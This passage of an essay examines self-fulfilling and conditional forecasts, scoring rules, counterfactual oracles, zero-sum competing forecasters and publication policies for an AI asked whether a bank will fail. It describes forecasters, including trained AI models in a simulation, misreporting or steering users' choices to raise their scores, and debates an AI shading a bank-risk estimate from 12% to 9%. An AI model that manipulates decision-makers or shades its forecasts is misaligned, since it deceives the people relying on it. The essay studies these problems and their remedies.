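The condition must also be specific. "Distancing" might mean closing schools or banning large gatherings, and the forecast could affect which one officials choose. Hudson shows that a decision-maker can search a long list of detailed options by repeatedly asking forecasters to compare one half with the other. A list of 1,024 options would take ten comparisons.

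Readers can easily overlook the condition attached to a forecast, as the 2014 Ebola forecast shows. It projected up to 1.4 million cases by early 2015 if there was no further intervention. The true number was far lower, partly because the projection helped to prompt an international response. *Real-Life Examples* lists the forecast as a possible fixed-point problem, but the low total doesn't show that the forecast was wrong, because its condition was not met.

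### Why conditional forecasters may still lie

A correct answer is useful only if the forecaster has a reason to give it. Suppose, in a less certain version of the epidemic, that the chance of a wave is 50% with distancing and 90% without, and that officials choose the policy with the lower forecast. If the forecaster reports both chances honestly, officials impose distancing and the forecaster's expected squared error is 0.25. If the forecaster falsely says that the chance with distancing is 95%, officials do nothing. The false forecast is then never tested, and the honest 90% forecast for doing nothing has an expected squared error of 0.09. The lie improves the forecaster's expected score and raises the chance of a wave from 50% to 90%.

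Sometimes even the forecast that people can check will be false. Suppose instead that the chance of a wave is 10% with distancing and 50% without, but officials will impose distancing only if the forecaster says it would bring the chance below 5%. An honest forecast leads to no distancing and an expected error of 0.25, while a forecast of 4% leads to distancing and an expected error of about 0.09. This lie happens to help the public by making a wave less likely, but it tells them the chance is 4% when it is 10%.

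Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary scoring rule can prevent such misreporting in general, except trivial ones such as giving every forecast the same score. They propose two fixes.

One option is to reward the forecaster mainly for the result of the decision, with a small bonus for accuracy. In the first example, suppose the forecaster earns 1 point if there is no wave, plus 0.3 × (1 − squared error). An honest forecast leads to distancing and earns 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75, or about 0.73 points on average. The lie earns 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.91, or about 0.37. The bonus can't exceed 0.3 points, which is less than the 0.4-point difference between the policies, so it can't make the worse policy score higher.

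This fix requires officials to put a value on every outcome, including the downsides of distancing, and to know roughly how much the policies differ. It also rewards the forecaster for what happens in the world. That may suit a human adviser, but it is the kind of reward Bengio and colleagues want to keep out of an AI predictor's training.

The other repair removes the effect of unpredictability from the score. Suppose the forecaster gives a 50% chance of a wave with distancing, and 11 of 20 similar regions that impose distancing have a wave. The observed rate is 55%, so the squared gap is 0.05², or 0.0025. Some gap is likely by chance, so the scorer subtracts an estimate of the expected squared gap, 0.55 × 0.45/19, or about 0.013. The penalty is slightly negative here, but for an honest forecaster it averages zero under either policy. The forecaster therefore gains nothing by leading officials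 to the policy with the more predictable outcome.

This method needs at least two comparable outcomes for each policy it scores, so it is of little use for a single national decision. It also removes the forecaster's reward for lying about an untried policy but doesn't penalise the lie. To penalise it, officials must sometimes use each policy regardless of the forecast, which could mean deliberately leaving some regions without distancing.

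### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a counterfactual oracle, which earns a reward only when nobody sees its answer. After each question, a random process occasionally causes an "erasure". An automated system then hides the answer, waits for the outcome and scores the oracle. In all other cases, people read the answer and the oracle earns nothing. Its reward is

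R = I × S,

where S is a proper score and I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise.

A hidden answer can't persuade anyone, so an oracle can't improve its score through manipulation, however capable it is. Its best strategy is to report what would happen if nobody read the answer. This also removes the choice between several self-fulfilling forecasts. The guarantee holds only if the automated scorer is secure and nobody asks a second oracle the same question after the first answer is erased. If the first oracle expected that to happen, its best answer would have to account for people reading the second oracle's answer.

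Even very rare erasures are enough, in principle, to make honesty the oracle's best strategy. But the oracle learns only from erasures, so if one answer in 100 is erased, it needs 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scored examples. More frequent erasures would speed up learning but leave people without an answer more often, which could be harmful if the question was about an epidemic. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a version in which erasures happen only in the model the system uses for planning, so people always get an answer. The forecasts would then depend on how well that model represents a world without them.

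Armstrong and O'Rourke tested their design on 26 imaginary companies. Each company had a fixed profit if nobody saw the forecast. If the forecast was published, the profit was 70% of that figure plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would earn 6 without a published forecast, the trained oracle predicts 6, and publishing this raises the profit to 7.8. A published forecast of 10.5 would have come true. The oracle's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones, because it was predicting what profits would be if nobody saw the forecast.

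Heitzig (2026) objects in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* that anyone who reads such an answer already knows its premise is false. A counterfactual oracle would recommend the country road to the drivers leaving the concert and cause the jam. But the objection is weaker for warnings, because officials deciding whether to act need to know what will happen if they don't. They also need a forecast of what distancing would achieve.

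Heitzig suggests that the oracle report a range set by a fixed rule, so that it can't choose between self-fulfilling answers. Suppose a start-up has a 40% chance of success if the oracle says nothing, while forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each be accurate if announced. If repeatedly correcting the forecast for its own effect would lower it from 40% to 10%, the oracle reports 10% to 40%. This assumes that people's reaction to a range falls within the span of their reactions to the individual values in it. A range that included all three self-fulfilling forecasts would be more even-handed, but the founder would learn very little from a forecast of 10% to 90%.

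### Competing forecasters

Hudson's remedy is to score two or more forecasters against each other. Each forecaster's score is their own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others, so the scores always add up to zero. If one forecaster steers officials towards an easily predicted policy, the others' accuracy rises just as much, so the steering doesn't improve that forecaster's score.

In the epidemic example, the chance of a wave is 50% with distancing and 90% without it. Suppose one forecaster is honest and the other falsely says 95% for distancing. Officials use the more favourable forecast for each policy, so they impose distancing. The honest forecaster's expected squared error is 0.25 and the liar's is about 0.45, so the liar loses by about 0.20. If both lie, officials do nothing and the forecasters tie at zero. An agreement to lie is unstable, however, because either forecaster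 could switch to an honest 50%, which would lead officials to impose distancing, and then win the contest by about 0.20.

Hudson proves that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes and forecasters alike, only zero-sum rules can guarantee that officials choose the policy they would prefer if they knew the true probabilities. Unlike Boeken and colleagues' first solution, zero-sum scoring doesn't require officials to assign a number to every outcome.

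In a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, Hudson trained models whose forecasts influenced a user's choices. With ordinary scoring, the models became more accurate about the actions the user chose but much less accurate about actions in general, and the user's results stopped improving early. With zero-sum scoring, both kinds of accuracy rose and the user's results kept improving. Models that had already learned to steer the user's choices did so less after zero-sum training.

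The main proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities, and Hudson leaves the case of forecasters with different information to future work. The simulation included some disagreement between forecasts, but nobody appears to have tested the method on real decisions. Competition also offers little protection against shared mistakes. If two copies of one AI model both wrongly predict that distancing is useless, both score zero, just as they would if they were right.

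## Choosing what to publish, when and to whom

Even an honest and accurate forecaster has to decide whether to publish, in what form and for whom. Suppose someone asks an AI assistant whether a certain bank will fail this month, in a public thread that thousands of its depositors are reading. As in the earlier bank example, a forecast below 50% leaves the chance of failure at 5%, while a higher one starts a run that raises it to 95%. If the AI doesn't answer, the chance is also 5%. The company that runs the AI has several options:

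| Policy | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| Publish a fixed point | Answers "5%" or "95%" |
| Describe the world without the forecast | Answers "5% if nobody had published a forecast" |
| Publish conditional forecasts | Answers "5% if depositors stay calm, 95% if they rush to withdraw" |
| Coarsen or delay | Answers "low risk", or gives a number after the weekend |
| Tell only those who can prevent harm | Sends its estimate to the bank's supervisor |
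| Publish nothing | Declines to answer |

### Publishing a forecast that comes true

Publishing a fixed point protects the forecaster's record and lets readers take the number at face value. But, as explained earlier, accuracy gives the company no reason to prefer 5% to 95%. To choose 5%, it has to care about something else, such as depositors' savings. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (2024) concludes that focusing only on accuracy isn't neutral and can harm the people whose behaviour a system predicts. It also concedes that judging models by their consequences requires moral judgments, such as how to weigh individual freedom against public health.

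If the company published a 95% chance of failure, the bank would probably fail and the forecast would look right. *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction* points out that such predictions produce no error signal, which makes it hard to hold anyone accountable for the outcome.

Even when only one forecast would come true, publishing it can do harm. Zezulka and Genin's *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* discusses pneumonia patients who also have asthma. Hospitals used to send these patients straight to intensive care, where few died, so a model trained on the records rates them as low-risk. If doctors rely on this rating and send them home, more will die.

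Suppose 5% of these patients would die if admitted to intensive care and 25% would die if sent home. Doctors admit none of them if the forecast risk is 5%, all of them if it is 25%, and a steadily rising share in between. The only forecast that comes true is 15%, because doctors then admit half the patients and 15% die. A forecast of 25% would lead doctors to admit everyone, and only 5% would die. Publishing the accurate forecast instead would therefore result in ten more deaths per hundred patients.

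Publishing a fixed point, a forecast that remains accurate after people react to it, suits forecasters whose reputation depends on their record and readers, such as insurers, who only need to know what will happen. It serves patients or depositors only if the predicted outcome is also good for them.

### Saying what would happen otherwise

An AI that forecasts what would happen if its forecast were not published, like the counterfactual oracle, would forecast 5% in the bank example, and that figure would also be accurate after publication. But suppose a weaker bank has a 12% chance of failing if nobody publishes a forecast, and its depositors will rush to withdraw if they see a forecast of 10% or more. Publishing 12% then raises the chance of failure to 95%.

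This kind of forecast is more useful as a warning to people who can prevent a disaster. According to the blog post *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, climate scientists' direst forecasts probably won't come true, largely because those forecasts prompted action. But if the scientists published forecasts that allowed for this action, they might weaken the concern behind it.

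A commenter on the post suggests reading many unconditional predictions as forecasts of a "default trajectory", or what will happen if nobody changes course. The commenter also objects that there is usually no real paradox, because a forecast that accounts for people's reaction often exists. The 1954 theorem supports this objection where its conditions hold, but the forecast that comes true may be less useful than the default one.

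Suppose a disaster has a 40% chance of happening if nobody acts, and every ten percentage points in a published forecast prompt enough precautions to lower that chance by six points. A forecast of 25% would be accurate, because the resulting precautions would lower the chance to 25%. Publishing 40% would lower it to 16%. The 40% figure is also accurate if the publisher clearly labels it as the chance without precautions, and it prevents more harm, provided the label doesn't make people take it less seriously.

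The label must also specify what the default includes, since "no new laws" and "no reaction from anyone" are different assumptions. The post suggests that forecasts of the risk from advanced AI vary so widely partly because people assume different responses from companies and governments without saying so. It recommends making forecasts explicitly conditional on those responses.

For the original bank, the AI would give both figures, 5% if depositors stay calm and 95% if they rush to withdraw. This helps a central bank that is deciding whether to guarantee deposits, because it shows how much damage a run would do. It helps individual depositors less, since they can't control what the others do. Publishing the figures might even start a run by reminding depositors that one would ruin the bank.

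Zezulka and Genin recommend conditional forecasts for officials who decide who gets help. A caseworker who reads that someone is at "high risk" of long-term unemployment may conclude that the person urgently needs training, or that training would be wasted. Giving the risk both with and without training removes this ambiguity and can also settle disputes between officials who want to help the worst-off and those who want the greatest overall benefit. Zezulka and Genin found in Swiss records that training tended to help high-risk workers more, so giving them priority could serve both aims.

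As with the conditional forecasts, this works only if a forecast affects nothing but the choice of option. Zezulka and Genin think this is realistic if the officials don't deliver the help themselves and either keep the forecast private or share it carefully. A public thread full of depositors doesn't meet these conditions.

### Less detail, a later date or a smaller audience

The AI could put banks into broad risk bands, such as "under 25%". If most banks in that band have a risk of about 1%, depositors have little reason to leave one with a 12% risk, because the band hides the difference. This helps the weaker bank but harms its depositors, who bear a risk they don't know about, and safer banks, which get no recognition for being safer. As with credit ratings, bands also create cliffs, where a small rise in risk, such as from 24% to 26%, moves a bank into a worse band.

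Delaying a verdict on a bank can give officials time to arrange a rescue before depositors react. A 2013 European Union regulation similarly required agencies to publish credit ratings of governments while markets were closed. But delay favours anyone who learns the verdict early, such as an employee who can sell the bank's shares, and it is useless if the bank fails first. It also works poorly for a chatbot, because a user who asks whether a bank is safe and is told to wait until the weekend will probably assume that it isn't.

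If the company tells only the bank's supervisor, the supervisor can inspect the accounts and arrange emergency funding without starting a run. Depositors benefit if this works, but if it doesn't, they lose the chance to protect themselves. If the forecast leaks, it could also cause more alarm than one published openly, because people would know that someone had hidden it.

Private warnings are also harder to check. Levmore (2026), in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, notes that a forecaster could send different predictions to separate audiences and later point to the ones that came true. But a prediction that nobody has seen is a clean test of skill, because it cannot have influenced the outcome. A company could keep this benefit and remove the opportunity to cheat by giving an auditor a sealed, dated copy of every forecast and allowing publication later.

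Refusing to answer is safe only if the AI does it consistently. If it gives figures for 95 of a country's 100 banks and declines to discuss the five weakest, depositors can infer from a refusal that their bank is one of the five. A rule against forecasting the failure of any named bank would avoid this, but it would also stop the AI from correcting a false rumour. If a run has already begun, publishing a 5% estimate of the bank's chance of failure might stop it, while silence would help whoever started the rumour. Depositors can also ask another company's AI.

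### Good forecasters who look wrong

A forecaster's reputation can suffer when people act on a useful warning. Levmore, a law professor, gives the example of a teacher who tells a student to expect to fail an exam. The student studies harder and passes, so the warning looks mistaken and other students may ignore the next one. Levmore thinks this can lead even excellent forecasters to say something they don't believe.

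The essay applies this idea to gifted investors, using Warren Buffett as its main example. Suppose Buffett buys a company's shares at $30 and the purchase pushes the price up to $33. Others may reasonably buy at the higher price, because Buffett probably expected the shares to gain more than 10%. Their purchases push the price up further, so the favourable verdict is self-fulfilling, at least until the company reports its earnings.

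An unfavourable verdict can do the opposite. Levmore imagines Buffett avoiding private equity, the business of investing in companies whose shares don't trade publicly. Suppose private equity firms have four equally large projects that return 14%, 12%, 8% and 6%, an average of 10%, while ordinary shares return 11%. Buffett says private equity is a poor investment, and investors withdraw half the money. The firms keep their two best projects, and their average return rises to 13%. His verdict now looks wrong, although it was right about the original four projects.

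Levmore argues that investors would be mistaken to abandon such a forecaster. A forecaster who cares most about the economy would accept sometimes looking wrong, because the verdict moved money to better uses. The argument is speculative, since Levmore offers no data showing that Buffett had this effect and says it would be hard to test because so much else affects returns. Levmore expects the effect to disappear as investors learn from repeated cases. That is less reassuring for warnings of rare disasters, because the public has few chances to learn from them.

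However, people don't always punish a forecaster whose warning prevents the outcome it predicted. Levmore points out that a student who passes after being warned of failure may thank the teacher. A forecaster can also state the warning's condition, as in "you will probably fail unless you study more", so that the warning isn't proved wrong if the student studies and passes.

### Whether to shade a verdict

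For the weaker bank, accuracy conflicts with avoiding harm. If the AI publishes its private estimate of 12%, depositors will cause a run. If it publishes 9%, they will stay, and the chance of failure will remain 12%. The only public forecast that would match the resulting chance of failure is 95%. It also has a lower expected squared error than the false 9%, at about 0.05 compared with 0.11. Should the AI understate the risk by three points to prevent a run?

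Some philosophers think a forecaster should report the facts and leave the consequences to others. *Performative Paternalism* (Ortmann, 2025) describes how Eric Winsberg and Stephanie Harvard, writing about Covid-19 models, argued that changing behaviour "is never a legitimate purpose for a model". Reasonable people can disagree about whether the benefits of social distancing outweigh its harms, so modellers who exaggerate a danger to encourage distancing make that decision for everyone else. Similarly, an AI that reports 9% instead of 12% takes a choice away from depositors who would have withdrawn their money at the higher figure.

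Shading also reduces the trust that makes a verdict influential. In an invented example from Zezulka and Genin, caseworkers in Graz, Austria, reserve the best training for people at moderate risk of long-term unemployment. The modellers want more women to get training, so they label more of them as moderate-risk. This works until the caseworkers notice that the estimates have changed. They suspect that the model now understates risk, so they start reserving places for people it rates as low-risk, who are more likely to be men.

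The same could happen with banks. Once depositors learn that the AI publishes a 9% risk when it estimates 12%, a forecast of 9% will no longer reassure them. A bank whose risk really is 9% might then suffer a run, and the AI would have to understate other banks' risks even more to reassure their depositors.

Other researchers argue that forecasters who know their predictions influence events can't disclaim responsibility for that influence. In *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions*, Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen (2025) say that predictions that steer the world create new responsibilities for developers, deployers, regulators and policymakers. However, being responsible for a prediction's effects doesn't entitle forecasters to lie. In earlier work on Covid-19, van Basshuysen, Khosrowi and others argued that people could later credit a model with reducing infections, but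 that modellers shouldn't design or choose a model for that purpose.

Ortmann finds this compromise unworkable, because a scientist who expects a forecast to change behaviour can't pretend otherwise. Ortmann argues that some choices between influential models unavoidably affect people without their consent, so making such a choice must sometimes be justifiable. Influence can be open and truthful, as when a doctor tells a patient "if you live healthier, you will live longer" in the hope of changing the patient's behaviour.

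In 2023, Michael Kim and Juan Carlos Perdomo formalized the idea of choosing predictions by their effects. As Perdomo explains, their method learns how outcomes depend on the decisions that follow from predictions, then finds the predictor with the lowest loss. That loss can measure how good the outcome is as well as how accurate the forecast is.

Suppose the loss is 1 if the original bank fails and 0 if it survives. Publishing 5% then has an expected loss of 0.05, and publishing 95% has an expected loss of 0.95. Any forecast below 50% also has an expected loss of 0.05, even if it is false, but adding a small penalty for squared error makes 5% the best choice. For the weaker bank, the same combined loss is lowest at a figure just under 10%, which is false. Minimising expected loss can therefore lead to either an honest forecast or a shaded one, depending on how people respond. Whoever chooses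 the loss also decides how much a false statement matters compared with a bank failure.

Defenders of plain reporting can reply that nobody gave an AI company the authority to choose that loss for the public. Zezulka and Genin add the practical objection that modellers who hide their attempt to steer people are being dishonest, and that people will stop relying on their predictions if they admit it.

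The other side can answer that plain reporting doesn't settle the original case, because 5% and 95% are both honest forecasts. Choosing 5% in that case doesn't reduce trust, since the forecast comes true. The forecast could still mislead if the AI presented it as a fixed fact about the bank, when it depends on depositors staying calm. For the weaker bank, a private warning to the supervisor is easier to defend than a false 9%, because the warning deceives nobody and could lead to action that reduces the 12% risk.

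The forecaster's role matters too. Ortmann notes that people may accept deliberate steering from central banks, which publish predictions partly to keep the public's expectations of inflation steady. In 2012 Mario Draghi, then president of the European Central Bank, promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. The bank had a public mandate and the power to act on his promise. An AI company has no such mandate and can't rescue a bank if depositors stop believing the company's forecasts.

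### Current rules and proposals

Most existing limits apply to older kinds of verdict, such as election polls and credit ratings. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to guard against feedback loops, in which biased outputs affect the data the system later learns from. That requirement could apply to a lender's model that retrains on its own decisions, but it wouldn't address a bank run started by a chatbot that never learns from it.

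X's entry test for AI note writers doesn't measure how their notes affect a post's spread. The main public tests of AI forecasters, including those run by Metaculus and ForecastBench, score the accuracy of forecasts but not their influence on events.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner want developers to evaluate a system's influence alongside its accuracy and the computing power it requires. Fybish and Susnjak suggest rating both the strength of a model's influence and the seriousness of its effects as low, medium or high, which gives a nine-cell grid that developers could use to decide how closely to monitor a system. The bank forecast would rate high on both scales, but the levels have no numerical thresholds, so assessors could easily disagree about less extreme cases.

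Khosrowi and van Basshuysen (2023), in *Making a Murderer*, propose a duty of explanation for tools such as COMPAS, which estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Developers and users would have to explain how the tool interacts with its social and institutional setting, including how a high score might lead to more crime. Explaining the tool's internal calculations wouldn't be enough. The equivalent for the bank forecast would be an account of who is likely to read it and what they might do.

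These proposals are not established practice. No major AI developer appears to have published a policy for choosing between forecasts that would each come true if published, or for deciding when to warn users that an answer could affect the event it describes. There also seems to be no common standard for recording which forecasts the public saw and when. Without such records, a company would struggle to find out whether its AI had contributed to a bank run, even if it wanted to take responsibility.
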